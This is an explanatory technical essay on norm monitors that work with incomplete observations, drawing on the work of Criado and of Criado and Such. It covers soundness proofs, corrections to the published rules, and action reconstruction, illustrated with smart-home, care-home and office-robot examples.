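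Under this definition, a norm can be violated even if nobody was able to comply with it. If the pharmacy failed to deliver the tablets, the obligation to give one by nine is still violated, although it would be unfair to blame the care worker.

### Coverage without a break

In the example with three time steps, the device that records *a* might run at steps 1 and 3 but be switched to another agent at step 2. The agent could then have done *a* at step 2, so the status of the obligation is unknown again. A device has to record every execution of the target for the whole time that the norm is relevant. Interruptions do not matter if they occur before the norm becomes relevant, after it expires, or after the monitor has seen the obligation fulfilled.

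Several devices can provide coverage together. If one camera films the medicines cupboard from eight until half past and another films it from then until nine, the cupboard is observed for the whole hour. But if the second camera starts a minute late, someone could have opened the cupboard unseen in that minute.

Criado's 2018 model has no need to mention continuity, because the owner chooses the devices in advance and they stay in place. An earlier design did move its attention around. Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, describe a monitor that can observe only a few agents at a time and chooses them anew at each step. In their example, three people use a shared file system, and a norm forbids anyone to open a file that somebody else already has open. The monitor can watch one of them:

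- The first user has not logged in and can only do so, which means that the monitor can take this action for granted.
- The second has a file open and can upload it, download it or close it. None of these would break the norm.
- The third has logged in and can log out, open the same file or open another one.

Only the third user could break the norm, so the monitor watches that user. It can report a violation if it sees one, but it may report that everyone obeyed the prohibition only if it knows what all three users did. This requirement is an early form of the condition on controlled actions, except that the monitor must cover all agents at a given step instead of all executions of a given action.

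The early rule is stricter than soundness requires. If the third user logs out, nobody can have opened the file that was already in use, since none of the second user's options involves opening a file. Nobody opens it in any compatible history, but the rule returns "unknown" because the monitor did not observe the second user.

Criado's 2018 experiments compared fixed devices with a monitor that switched what it observed during the run. Even with the budget to observe most of the actions, the switching monitor could not detect violated obligations or fulfilled prohibitions, because it could never rule out that someone had executed the target action while it was observing something else.

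A device can also stop recording on its own, and its design then determines whether a missing entry still shows that nobody acted. If the care home's dispenser loses power and stays locked, nobody can take a tablet, so the lack of entries still means that nobody did. If it loses power and unlocks, workers can take tablets without leaving a record. The same problem arises with a sensor on a window frame, because people can open the window when the sensor's battery is flat. A device that blocks an action whenever it cannot record it helps to keep the record complete, although the ability to block actions does not by itself guarantee that every action is recorded.

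### Other inferences from silence

Researchers in other fields have studied the same inference from "there is no record of it" to "it is not so". One of these fields is planning, the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner built for a program that carried out tasks on Unix computers.

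The program keeps one database of facts and another that states where those facts are complete. They call the statements in the second database local closed-world information. The Unix command *ls -a*, for example, lists every file in a directory. After running it on a directory called /tex, the program stores the names it found and adds the statement

LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

which means that if any file f is in /tex, the database contains that fact. When someone asks whether a particular file is in /tex and the database does not list it, the program looks for such a statement. If it has one, it answers "false", and otherwise it answers "unknown". It therefore applies Reiter's closed-world assumption to the directories it has listed in full and the open-world assumption to everything else.

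This means the program does not have to store the endless list of files that are not in /tex or repeat a search that was already complete. If it queries Alaska Airlines for a flight from Seattle to San Francisco under $80 and finds none, it does not need to query travel agents about the airline's flights, as long as it has the information that the airline's own list is complete.

Golden and colleagues also describe how coverage ends. Suppose the program has the current length of every file in a directory. If it compresses one, it no longer has that file's current length. If it moves a new file into the directory, it may not have that file's length. In either case its information about the lengths is no longer complete, but measuring the file would make it complete again. Moving a file out leaves the information complete, because the program still has the lengths of all the files that remain.

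Their method concerns facts at a particular moment, whereas most norms in Criado's model concern actions over a period. A complete list of files at noon can show that a forbidden file is not there at noon, but someone could have created it at ten and deleted it at eleven. To report whether anyone created the file, a monitor needs a complete record of file creation throughout the morning.

The philosophical version of the inference relies on a person's own beliefs. Most people who believe that they have no elder brother never had anyone tell them so. They reason that if they had one they would know about him, and that they know of none. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, modelled an ideally rational agent who reasons about his own beliefs in this way. If L stands for "I believe that" and P for "I have an elder brother", the reasoning is:

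P → LP  
¬LP  
therefore ¬P

The step is logically valid, so if a man who reasons like this later discovers an elder brother, one of his premises must have been false, probably P → LP, the belief that he would have known. Likewise, a monitor can reason validly from a missing record and still reach a false verdict. If the norm was relevant when the monitor thought it was, the false premise was that the action was controlled.

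The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has examined a version of this inference that relies on other people: "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." For example, someone who has read nothing about an earthquake in the capital concludes that there has not been one. This is reasonable only if there are people who would find out about such an event and report it, they have had enough time to do so, and their report would have reached the person drawing the conclusion. A manager who reasons that somebody would have told her about a missed dose relies on all of these conditions, even though the staff may be busy and the resident may be confused.

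The inferences differ in what is missing and in what has to be true before its absence proves anything:

| Inference | What is missing | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Criado's rules | a record of the target | the devices record every execution while the norm is relevant |
| Local closed-world reasoning | a fact in the database | the database contains every true fact of this kind, and nothing has changed unnoticed since |
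| Moore's elder brother | a belief | the person would have the belief if it were true, and can tell what he believes |
| Goldberg's unheard news | a report | someone would find out and report it, the news has had time to spread, and it would reach this person |

### How anyone could know that coverage is complete

All four depend on a claim that coverage is complete, which is difficult to establish. "Every execution leaves a record" means that no execution goes unrecorded, so it has the same form as the claim that people have obeyed a prohibition. Recorded executions cannot prove it, however many there are, because a single unrecorded one would refute it and would not appear in the record.

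A second source of information can reveal a gap in control. On the drug rounds described earlier, observers saw patients receive two doses that nurses had not signed for, which is enough to show that giving a dose was not a controlled action on those wards. If the observers had seen no such doses, the claim that it was controlled would have been better supported, but only for the shifts they watched and for nurses who knew they were being watched.

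A designer can also argue from how the system works that an unseen action was not done. The argument is strongest when leaving a record is part of the action, as it is with signing a chart. Otherwise, the designer has to find every way of performing the action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". A mechanism that watches for messages has to cover all of these ways.

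The care home's dispenser has the same weakness. The resident's daughter could bring tablets from home, or a worker could borrow one from another resident's packet. In the smart home, someone could turn off the air conditioner by unplugging it, and a device that records only control panel use would miss this. If the owner defined *turnOff* as pressing the button on the panel, coverage would be complete, but a norm about *turnOff* would no longer apply to unplugging the air conditioner, which the owner may care about just as much.

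People who want to hide an action look for routes the designer overlooked. Schneider therefore adds that the program must not be able to interfere with the mechanism that watches it. His shortcut uses a filter to decide which steps the mechanism receives, so a program that corrupts the filter can hide its steps. Trials with cooperative users are weak evidence of coverage, because such users take the ordinary routes, which the designer already knows about.

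Better reasoning methods cannot check whether a statement of coverage is true. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, presents a sound and complete method that includes the earlier one by Etzioni, Golden and Weld as a special case, but these guarantees concern only what follows from a given statement of coverage. Golden and colleagues assume that no hidden outside events make the program's information false. In practice, their program relaxed this assumption by giving expiry times to its beliefs, including those about coverage, and by recovering from errors when the information proved wrong. Expiry times and error recovery would also suit a list of controlled actions, since a new door or a second thermostat can make the list false.

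A designer who needs a sound monitor should leave an action off the list if it might go unrecorded, as with any doubtful rule about the world. If the list includes an action that people can perform unrecorded, the monitor may punish someone who did her duty or reward someone who broke a prohibition. The mistake does not affect verdicts based on actions the monitor saw.

Comparing two records that are meant to cover opposite events can show that at least one is incomplete. Suppose the care home believes that workers sign the chart for every tablet they give and enter every missed dose in an incident book. One morning the box on the chart is blank and the incident book has no entry. If the chart is complete, the resident missed her dose, but if the incident book is complete, she received it. These conclusions contradict each other, so the manager can tell that at least one record is incomplete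 without having watched anyone.

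## Knowing that the norm applied, and the proof of soundness

Even a complete record of an action may not be enough to tell whether it violated a norm. Suppose the smart home's owner has bought only the window device r2, which accurately records every opening of the window. Norm n3 forbids opening the window only while the air conditioner is on, and r2 does not observe the air conditioner. A monitor that reported every opening as a violation would therefore also punish people who opened the window while the air conditioner was off, which n3 allows.

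Criado's rules therefore let the monitor judge an observed action only if it knows that the norm was relevant. Criado and Such had already separated possible from certain relevance in 2016. Their monitor considered possibly relevant norms when choosing which agents to watch, but reported only on norms that were certainly relevant.

### How the monitor updates its partial state

Relevance depends on facts about the world, so the monitor has to keep its partial state up to date. Let sₜ be the true state of the world at step t and ŝₜ the monitor's partial state. In Criado's model, the monitor knows every fact at step 0. From then on it has four sources of information:

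1. **Preconditions of observed actions.** If a device records someone raising the temperature, the air conditioner must have been on, so the monitor adds this to ŝₜ.
2. **Sensed facts.** Device r2 senses whether the window is open, so the monitor adds the answer to ŝₜ₊₁.
3. **Postconditions of observed actions.** If the monitor observes someone turning off the air conditioner, it adds "the air conditioner is off" to ŝₜ₊₁.
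4. **Invariant facts.** These are facts in ŝₜ that no unseen action could have changed, and the monitor copies them into ŝₜ₊₁.

Everything else becomes unknown. In symbols, where sensed(S) stands for what the installed devices sense at the new step:

ŝₜ ← ŝₜ ∪ pre(Obsₜ)  
ŝₜ₊₁ ← sensed(S) ∪ post(Obsₜ) ∪ inv(ŝₜ)

To find the invariant facts, the monitor checks every action that its devices do not control. Such an action is plausible unless something in ŝₜ contradicts its precondition. A fact is invariant if no plausible action would make it false. For example, suppose the owner has only r2 and ŝₜ includes the fact that the air conditioner is off. Somebody could turn it on unseen, so that fact is not invariant. But nobody can adjust the thermostat while the air conditioner is off, so the thermostat setting is invariant for that step.

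*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* began with a cruder rule. If the monitor missed even one agent's action, it kept only the preconditions and postconditions of the actions it had observed. In the example with three robots, the monitor had no information about the second robot's position after the first step, although the robot could have reached only two of the six offices. A rule that keeps invariant facts would let the monitor rule out three of the other four offices immediately.

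The published formula for invariant facts needs correcting because it considers only uncontrolled actions. Suppose r2 records someone opening a window that the monitor knew was shut. No uncontrolled action can open the window, so the formula counts "shut" as invariant and copies it forward. The sensor adds "open", and the new partial state contains both. Criado's worked example contains only "open", so the contradiction is probably unintended.

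The 2016 paper has a formula without this problem. Criado and Such drop any fact that an observed action changed and any fact that an unobserved agent might have changed. In their file-sharing example, the monitor sees the third user open a file, so it drops "the third user does not have this file open". It also drops "the second user has this file open", because it was not watching the second user, who may have closed the file. The rest of this section uses the 2018 rules with this correction.

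### How the monitor tracks relevance

The monitor works out at each step whether it knows that a norm n is relevant (αₙ), knows that it is not (¬αₙ), or does not know. It enters αₙ in the next partial state if two conditions hold:

- In the current partial state, the activation condition is satisfied or the norm is already marked as relevant.
- The monitor knows that at least one fact in the expiry condition is false.

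It enters ¬αₙ if it knows that the whole expiry condition is satisfied. Otherwise it enters neither.

The second requirement prevents the monitor from relying on old information. Suppose it knew at one step that the air conditioner was on but can no longer tell. Norm n3 may have expired, so after the next update the monitor no longer treats n3 as relevant. The monitor must establish at every step that the norm has not expired instead of copying αₙ forward as an invariant fact.

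Losing track of relevance also affects later verdicts. The monitor copies the entry ¬βₙ, "target not observed", forward only while it knows that the norm is still relevant, so any gap in that knowledge removes the entry. Even if the monitor later finds out that the norm is relevant, it cannot report that nobody performed the target, because somebody may have done so during the gap.

These rules add a delay that is not in the definition of a norm. By that definition, n3 is relevant in any state in which the air conditioner is on. But the monitor uses the facts at one step to decide which norms are relevant at the next. If somebody turns on the air conditioner at step 0, it is on from step 1, but the monitor marks n3 as relevant only from step 2. The monitor also keeps n3 marked for one step after the air conditioner has gone off. The 2015 and 2016 papers have no such delay, because their monitors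 check a norm's condition in the same state in which the agent acts.

One can treat the delay as part of the norm's meaning, so that n3 takes effect one step after the air conditioner goes on and lapses one step after it goes off. The proofs depend on this reading, because without it the monitor would miss a window opened at step 1 and could later report that the household had fulfilled n3.

### A violation in full view

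Criado traces what happens if the owner installs only r2, the cheaper device. The household turns on the air conditioner at step 0, raises the temperature at step 1, and opens the window at step 2. This violates n1, which forbids raising the temperature, and then n3.

| Step | Action | Does r2 record it? | Facts the monitor knows when the action happens | Relevance of the broken norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
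| 0 | turnOn | no | everything | no norm broken | none |
| 1 | increase | no | window shut, thermostat at baseline | n1 known to be relevant | unknown |
| 2 | open | yes | window shut | n3 unknown | unknown |

At step 0 the monitor knows that the air conditioner is off, so it marks n3 as not relevant for step 1. It cannot observe anyone turning on the air conditioner, and since somebody might have done so, it no longer knows at step 1 whether the air conditioner is on. It still knows that the thermostat is at its baseline, because nobody could have changed it at step 0. (Criado's version of the trace drops this fact one step early, which makes no difference to the verdicts.)

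At step 1 the monitor knows that n1 is relevant, because n1 is relevant from that step on. It misses the violation because it cannot observe the thermostat. By step 2 it also no longer knows the thermostat setting, since somebody may have turned on the air conditioner at step 0 and raised the temperature at step 1, as happened here.

When somebody opens the window, the monitor records the action and learns that the window is now open. But it does not know whether the air conditioner was on, and therefore whether n3 was relevant, so it cannot report the violation.

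"Unknown" is the only sound answer for any monitor with the same device, because the record from r2 is also compatible with a history in which the air conditioner stayed off throughout and somebody opened the window on a warm day. Nobody breaks any norm in that history. With both devices installed, the monitor would have observed someone turning on the air conditioner, marked n3 as relevant at step 2 and reported both violations.

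### Why everything in the partial state is true

Criado's first theorem states that the monitor never has a false belief about the world. For every step t,

sₜ ⊨ ŝₜ

which means that everything in the partial state holds in the true state.

The proof is by induction. At step 0 the monitor knows the full state, so the theorem holds. Suppose it holds at step t−1 but the monitor has a false fact at step t, say "the window is shut" when the window is open. There are four possibilities:

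- **A device senses the window.** The sensor is accurate, so the monitor would have "open" and not "shut".
- **An observed action opened the window at step t−1.** The monitor would have added the action's postcondition, which is "open".
- **An unseen action opened the window at step t−1.** The action took place, so its precondition was true at step t−1. Everything in ŝₜ₋₁ was also true, so nothing in it contradicted the precondition. The monitor therefore counted the action as plausible and did not copy "shut" forward.
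- **The window was already open at step t−1.** By the induction hypothesis, the monitor did not have "shut" at that step, so it could not have copied it forward.

The first two cases lead to a contradiction only if a partial state can never contain both "open" and "shut", so the proof relies on the correction to the invariance formula. The published proof also does not discuss facts that the monitor learns from the preconditions of observed actions, but these cause no difficulty. If the monitor sees someone open a window, the action happened, so the window was shut beforehand.

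The third case explains why the monitor may treat an action as impossible only if it knows that the action's precondition was false. If the monitor ignored an action because it seemed unlikely, that action might have changed a fact that the monitor then copied forward. This false fact could make other actions look impossible at the next step, and the monitor would then copy forward more facts that it should have dropped.

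### Why the verdicts are sound

The second theorem states that the monitor is sound. Criado proves it by considering how each kind of verdict could be wrong.

When the monitor observes the target and reports that agents fulfilled an obligation or violated a prohibition, the report is true if the agents performed the target while the norm was relevant. They did perform it, because every observed action really happened. The norm was also relevant, because if it had never activated or had already expired, the monitor would have had to rely on a false fact about the activation or expiry condition, which the first theorem rules out.

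For reports that agents violated an obligation or fulfilled a prohibition, Criado considers three possible errors:

- Somebody performed the target unseen. This cannot happen, because the devices record every execution of a controlled action.
- The monitor observed the target but did not know at the time that the norm was relevant. In that case it would have lost the entry "target not observed", and the rule requires this entry.
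- The norm was never relevant, or it has not expired. The monitor would again have needed a false fact about the world.

This list omits the case where the monitor observed the target while knowing that the norm was relevant, but still has the entry "target not observed" when the norm expires. That should be impossible, because the monitor is supposed to change the entry when it observes the target. However, the published rules allow it at one step, which this section explains later.

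### What happens when an assumption fails

Besides the condition on controlled actions, the proofs assume that the initial state is fully known, the monitor's observations are accurate, actions always have the same effects, and only actions change the world. Each of these assumptions can easily fail in an ordinary house or care home.

Suppose the installer tells the monitor that the air conditioner is on when it is off, and the owner has bought only r2. The monitor marks n3 as relevant for step 1. If somebody then opens the window, the monitor reports a violation, although the air conditioner has been off all day.

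The monitor can start with incomplete knowledge, or none, because the induction requires only that everything in ŝ₀ is true, and an empty partial state satisfies this. The algorithm in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* starts from an empty state. A monitor that starts with less knowledge will answer "unknown" more often, but it will not make false reports.

Criado also assumes, "without loss of generality", that no norm is relevant at the start. Suppose a care worker gives the resident her tablet at quarter past eight, and the care home switches on its monitor at half past. The monitor begins with the obligation marked as not relevant. At the next step it detects that the norm is relevant, treats it as newly relevant, and records "target not observed". At nine it wrongly reports that the staff failed to give the tablet. The monitor should leave the relevance of a norm open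 at the start unless it can establish that the norm was not yet relevant.

An inaccurate sensor can cause a false report even if the monitor observes the target correctly. Suppose both devices are installed, but the sensor on the air conditioner is stuck at "on". The monitor then treats n3 as relevant all the time and reports a violation whenever somebody opens the window. The report is false if the air conditioner is off, because n3 does not forbid opening the window then.

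Actions do not always have the same effects either. The owner might replace r1 with a cheaper device that records button presses but does not sense whether the air conditioner is running. If somebody presses "on" when a fuse has blown, the air conditioner stays off, but the monitor still adds the usual postcondition, "the air conditioner is on". Two steps later, when somebody opens the window, it wrongly reports a violation. A sensor would have detected that the air conditioner was off, but the published update adds both sensed facts and postconditions without giving either priority. The partial state would then contain both "on" and "off", and a designer would need an extra rule to decide between them.

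With the same cheap device, a power cut violates the last assumption. The air conditioner goes off without anyone pressing a button, so the monitor keeps "the air conditioner is on" as an invariant fact. It reports a violation if someone opens the window during the power cut. Unplugging the air conditioner has the same effect if the designer left that off the list of actions.

The care worker's obligation breaks this assumption even without an accident, because nine o'clock arrives whether or not anybody acts. A monitor without a clock would treat "it is not yet nine" as permanently true, so it would count a tablet given at noon as fulfilling the obligation. A designer can avoid this by treating the clock as another agent and having the monitor observe every tick. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* notes in passing that one could relax the assumption if monitors observed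 state changes as well as actions. That works for the facts a sensor covers, but the monitor still needs the assumption for all the others.

### The last relevant step

The second proof omits the case where somebody performs the target for the first time at the last step at which the monitor treats the norm as relevant. Criado does not discuss this case, but anyone can check it by applying the published definitions one step at a time.

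Suppose the owner has both devices and adds an obligation:

n4 = ⟨O, close, air conditioner on, air conditioner off⟩

Someone must close the window while the air conditioner is running. The window starts open and the air conditioner starts off. Somebody turns on the air conditioner at step 0, turns it off at step 2 and closes the window at step 3.

| Step | Action | Air conditioner before the action | Is n4 marked as relevant? | Entry about the target | Report |
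|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | turnOn | off | no | none | none |
| 1 | none | on | no | none | none |
| 2 | turnOff | on | yes | not observed | none |
| 3 | close | off | yes | not observed | fulfilled |
| 4 | none | off | no | none | violated |

At step 3 the monitor observes the target while n4 is marked as relevant, so it reports that the household fulfilled the obligation. It should now change its entry to "target observed". But that entry would go into the partial state for step 4, and under the published rule the monitor writes an entry there only if the norm is still relevant then. n4 has expired by step 4, so the monitor writes nothing.

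At step 4 the monitor sees that n4 has just expired and checks the entry from step 3, which is "not observed" because the monitor made it before anybody closed the window. Closing the window is a controlled action, so the monitor concludes that nobody closed it and reports a violation. If the monitor applies rewards and sanctions automatically, it rewards the household for closing the window and then punishes the household for not closing it.

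The same thing happens with n3 if the window starts shut and somebody opens it at step 3. The monitor reports a violation at step 3 and a fulfilment at step 4.

One of the two reports is false under either interpretation of relevance. If the delay is part of the norm's meaning, n4 was still relevant at step 3, so the household fulfilled it and the second report is false. If n4 is relevant only while the air conditioner is on, the household closed the window too late and the first report is false. The second theorem therefore does not hold for the rules as published.

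The repair is simple. Before reporting that an obligation has been violated or a prohibition fulfilled, the monitor should also check that it did not observe the target at the previous step:

target ∉ Obsₜ₋₁

In the example, the monitor observed someone closing the window at step 3, so it no longer reports a violation at step 4. The entry covers all the earlier steps and the new check covers the last step, which closes the gap in the proof.

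This repair keeps the delay. A designer who wants norms to apply without the delay can decide relevance at each step from the partial state for that same step. The new check is still necessary, because if an agent performed the target at the last step before the norm expires, the old rules would again produce both verdicts.

Criado's pseudocode has a different problem. Line 18 checks for "target not observed" in the current partial state, whereas the definition uses the previous one. Because the norm has just expired, the current partial state contains no entry about the target, so the condition can never hold. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would never report a violated obligation or a fulfilled prohibition, though it would not give contradictory verdicts. The simulations presumably ran different code, since Criado reports that a monitor with every device can detect all violations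 and fulfilments.

A designer can solve both problems by keeping the entry for one more step. If the norm was relevant at the step that has just ended, the monitor updates the entry even if the norm has now expired. In the example, the entry would be "target observed" at step 4, and the monitor would not report a violation. If nobody had closed the window, the entry would be "target not observed", and the monitor would correctly report the violation at line 18.

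### Before a norm becomes relevant

The published rules also lose information before a norm activates, which makes the monitor less complete but not unsound. A monitor enters "not relevant" only if it can establish that the expiry condition is satisfied. This works well for n3, because when the air conditioner is off, the expiry condition is satisfied and the norm has not activated.

The care worker's obligation is different because at seven in the morning it is neither past eight, when the norm activates, nor past nine, when it expires. The monitor starts with the norm marked as not relevant, but no rule lets it renew that mark at the next step, so relevance becomes unknown. At eight, the monitor can infer that the norm is relevant but not that it has just become relevant, so it never enters "target not observed". Even with a clock and a dispenser that logs every tablet, it outputs "unknown"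 at nine if nobody has given the dose.

An additional rule restores the verdict. If a norm was not relevant at one step and the monitor knows that some fact in the norm's activation condition was false at that step, the norm is still not relevant at the next step. The rule is sound because a norm cannot become relevant until its whole activation condition holds. The monitor can then keep the mark from seven until eight, start the entry about the target at the right time, and report at nine that the staff failed to give the tablet.

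## Working out unseen actions from their traces

When a box on the chart is blank, the care home's manager may learn more by counting the tablets in the packet. If it held 14 tablets at eight o'clock and 13 at nine, somebody took one out in between, although nobody saw it. Other unseen actions leave traces too. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* gives the example of a black market, where the authorities cannot watch the sales but can detect the laundering of the money.

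In this paper (preprint 2015, journal article 2017), Criado and Such use such traces in a process they call reconstruction. Their monitor compares what it knows about the world before and after a step and works out which unseen actions must have happened in between. It can then report a violated prohibition or a fulfilled obligation without having seen the prohibited or required action.

### Three robots and six offices

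In the paper's example, three robots, r1, r2 and r3, handle requests in six offices, a to f. A norm forbids a robot from entering any office that another robot occupies at the start of the step, even if the other robot is leaving. Norms in this paper have a single condition instead of separate activation and expiry conditions, so the monitor checks each step independently.

At the start, r1 is in a, r2 is in d and r3 is in e, and the monitor knows this. Cameras cover the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. From d a robot can reach a or e, and from e it can reach a, d or f, all through corridors without cameras. The robots then make these moves:

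| Robot | First step | On camera? | Second step | On camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a to b | yes | b to c | yes |
| r2 | d to a | no | a to e | no |
| r3 | e to a | no | a to b | yes |

In the first step, r2 and r3 both break the norm by entering a, which r1 occupies.

In the second step, a camera records r3 leaving a for b, so r3 must have been in a when the first step ended. It had started in e, from which it could have reached a, d or f. Since a robot cannot be in two offices at once, it must have moved from e to a. The monitor can therefore report that r3 broke the norm.

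No camera ever records r2. The monitor can establish only that r2 started in d and could have gone to a or e. But r1 occupied a and r3 occupied e, so either move would have broken the norm. The monitor can therefore report that r2 broke the norm without identifying which office r2 entered.

Criado and Such call a violation identified if the monitor knows which action broke the norm, as with r3. They call it discovered if the monitor knows that the agent broke a norm but not which action broke it, as with r2. They use the same terms for fulfilments.

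Reconstruction also fills in the partial state. Of the 18 facts about which robot is in which office at the end of the first step, the cameras alone give the monitor three: r1 is in b, r1 is not in a, and r3 is in a. Reconstruction raises this to 15 and leaves open only whether r2 is in a, d or e.

(In the second step r3 breaks the norm again, by entering b while r1 is still there. This time a camera records it, so even a monitor without reconstruction can report the violation.)

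### If a robot can stand still

The monitor based its verdict on r3 on where r3 turned up later. It based its verdict on r2 on the fact that r2 had no lawful move, so it could have reached that verdict from the starting positions alone, before r2 moved.

That verdict therefore assumes that r2 had to move. In the 2015 preprint, every agent performs one action at every step. The published version allows agents to do nothing but leaves this option out of the robot example "for the sake of clarity and simplicity". According to a footnote, the monitor cannot conclude that r2 has left d, because the method should also work where agents need not move at every step. But if r2 might still be in d, it might have complied with the norm by standing still, and the monitor would have to answer "unknown".

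The verdict on r3 survives. It was in e before the step and in a after it, so it cannot have stood still.

However, the published definitions would not reach this verdict either. They test whether an action's postcondition contradicts what the monitor knows about the next state. Standing still has no postcondition, so it passes the test for r3, even though a robot that stood still in e could not be in a afterwards. Both algorithms would then count two possible actions for r3 and identify nothing. To fix this, the monitor should also carry forward every known fact that none of the assumed actions changes. If r3 stood still and nobody else could move it, "r3 is in e" would still be true, which would contradict the sighting in a. The error makes the monitor less complete but does not make it unsound.

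The verdict on r2 also depends more on the map than the verdict on r3 does. If the designer overlooked a corridor from d to c, which was empty, then r2 had a lawful move, and the report that it broke the norm may be false. An overlooked corridor does not affect the verdict on r3, because r3 entered a whichever route it took.

Criado's 2018 model always lets an agent do nothing. In such a setting, a monitor can discover a violation like r2's only if it has separate evidence that the agent acted. A sensor on the robot's wheels would be enough, even if it did not record the direction.

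Criado and Such leave aside whether an agent is to blame. If robots must move, r2 could not have complied, while r3 could have gone to f, which was free. When an agent has only forbidden actions available, the norm may be badly designed, or the agent may have caused the situation itself, as when a driver lawfully starts to overtake but can finish only by breaking the speed limit.

### Two algorithms

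The monitor judges each step after observing the next one. It adds what the new observations imply about the state just before them, then reconstructs the earlier step and gives its verdicts.

Full reconstruction looks at all unseen agents together. It chooses a possible action for one agent, adds the precondition to the earlier state and the postcondition to the later state, and repeats this for the next agent. A combination is a solution if its actions are compatible with one another, with the observed actions and with both states. When the search has found every solution, the monitor keeps only the actions that occur in all of them. The robot example has two solutions:

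- r2 moves from d to a, and r3 moves from e to a.
- r2 moves from d to e, and r3 moves from e to a.

Both include r3's move from e to a, so the monitor treats it as if it had observed it.

The number of combinations grows exponentially. If 50 unseen robots have two possible moves each, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than a million billion. With |Ag| agents, |D| kinds of action and at most I ways of carrying out each kind, the paper's upper limit on the amount of computation is of the order of |Ag|^(|D| × I).

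Approximate reconstruction takes each unseen agent separately and lists the actions that fit the states before and after. If only one action is possible, the monitor adds its precondition and postcondition to its information about those states. This may rule out actions by other agents, so the monitor goes through the remaining agents again until nothing changes. Finally, if an agent still has several possible actions and all are forbidden, or all are obligatory, the monitor records a discovered violation or fulfilment, respectively. The running time is of the order of |Ag|² × |D| × I. For the 50 robots, the monitor would check 100 moves per round for at most about 50 rounds.

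### Verdicts that the algorithms miss

The test that considers every compatible history would give a verdict in all six of the following situations, but the algorithms give one in only some of them.

| What follows from the evidence | Full | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent had only one possible action, as with r3 | verdict | verdict |
| All of an agent's possible actions break the norm, as with r2 | unknown | verdict |
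| Other agents' options rule out all but one of an agent's actions | verdict | unknown |
| Some agent broke the norm, but it could be any of several | unknown | unknown |
| Nobody performed the target, although some actions remain unclear | unknown | unknown |
| A later sighting settles an earlier step | unknown | unknown |

Full reconstruction misses r2's violation because it compares the actions in its two solutions, which share no action by r2. The all-histories test detects the violation because it compares verdicts, and r2 breaks the norm in both solutions.

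The approximate method can miss verdicts that depend on how agents' actions fit together. Suppose that lifting a resident takes two care workers and that only Anna and Ben are on shift. The evidence shows that Anna was either lifting a resident or giving out tablets, and that Ben was either on the phone or in the kitchen. Ben wasn't helping to lift anyone in either case, so Anna must have been giving out tablets. Full reconstruction finds this, but the approximate method checks Anna's actions without considering Ben's, so it keeps both possibilities for her.

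Both methods can report a violation only if they can attribute it to a particular agent. Suppose two unseen robots must each move into one of two offices. One office is occupied and the other has room for only one robot, so at least one robot must have committed a violation by entering the occupied office. But each robot has a lawful move when the monitor considers it separately, and the solutions have no action in common, so neither method reports the violation.

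The verdicts in the fifth row, that agents fulfilled a prohibition or violated an obligation, are the hardest to reach. In the robot example, r1 went to b, r3 went to a, and r2 went to a or e. Nobody entered d, so the robots complied with the prohibition on entering it. But Criado and Such let the monitor report this only if it has identified every agent's action, and it has not identified r2's. Checking that none of the unseen agents' possible actions is the target would be enough. This check would also work if r2 could stand still, because staying in d is not moving into it.

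The last row arises because the monitor reconstructs each step only once. Suppose r1 had started in c, so that a was free and only e was occupied. Then r2 moves from d to e, which breaks the norm, then to a, and then to b, where a camera records it for the first time. If robots must move at every step, this sighting is enough to determine the whole route. If r2 had gone straight to a, it would have had to leave during the second step and could not have been there at the end of it. But by the time of the sighting, the monitor has already reported "unknown" for the first step, and it does not revise that result.

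Other monitors wait for later evidence. *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan*, by Micalizio and Torasso, describes a monitor that cannot always tell whether a team member's action succeeded. It leaves such outcomes open until it can infer them from certain later actions, within a limited time window.

Criado and Such call full reconstruction complete in one place and say in another that it "does not guarantee completeness". Both statements can be true if the first refers to the search, which finds every combination of actions for one step, and the second refers to the monitor, which does not report every violation that follows from those combinations.

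### Choosing which violation to record

It is harder to set a sanction for a discovered violation. Suppose the penalty is small for entering a when it is occupied and large for entering e, a laboratory, and the monitor knows only that r2 did one or the other. Criado and Such suggest that, where the presumption of innocence applies, the monitor should assume the agent broke the less important norm. For a discovered fulfilment, it should assume the agent fulfilled the most important one.

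This is a reasonable rule for sanctions, but the assumption may be false. The report that r2 broke the norm is sound, but the claim that it entered e is a guess. The preprint itself records a move from d to e when r2 had actually gone to a. The algorithms keep such guesses apart from the observed actions so that they do not enter the partial state and cause further errors. Readers of the monitor's log should also be able to tell the two apart.

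The rule also gives an agent that intends a serious violation an incentive to make sure that a minor one would explain the evidence equally well, because this can reduce its penalty. Some responses avoid this problem because they do not depend on which action took place. Criado and Such mention banning the agent, stopping it, or watching it more closely.

### How much reconstruction adds

Criado and Such measured the benefit by simulating the robots in randomly generated buildings with randomly placed cameras. At each step, every robot chose randomly among its available moves. They ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each. Large scenarios had 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. Full reconstruction was too slow for most of these, so they also ran small scenarios with 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. The plain monitor used only the moves it observed.

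The table gives the percentage of violations that each monitor detected. For the approximate method, the first figure is for identified violations and the second for discovered ones.

| Corridors watched | Large: plain | Large: approximate | Small: plain | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
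| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In the large scenarios, with 60% of corridors watched, reconstruction raised detection from 55% to about 81%. In the small scenarios, with 40% watched, it more than doubled detection. The approximate method did slightly better there than the full one if we count discovered violations, which full reconstruction does not report. The approximate method lost almost nothing by considering robots separately, because there was only one norm and no robot's move depended on another's. With no cameras, neither method detected anything, because the algorithm starts with an empty partial state and has no way to determine where any robot is.

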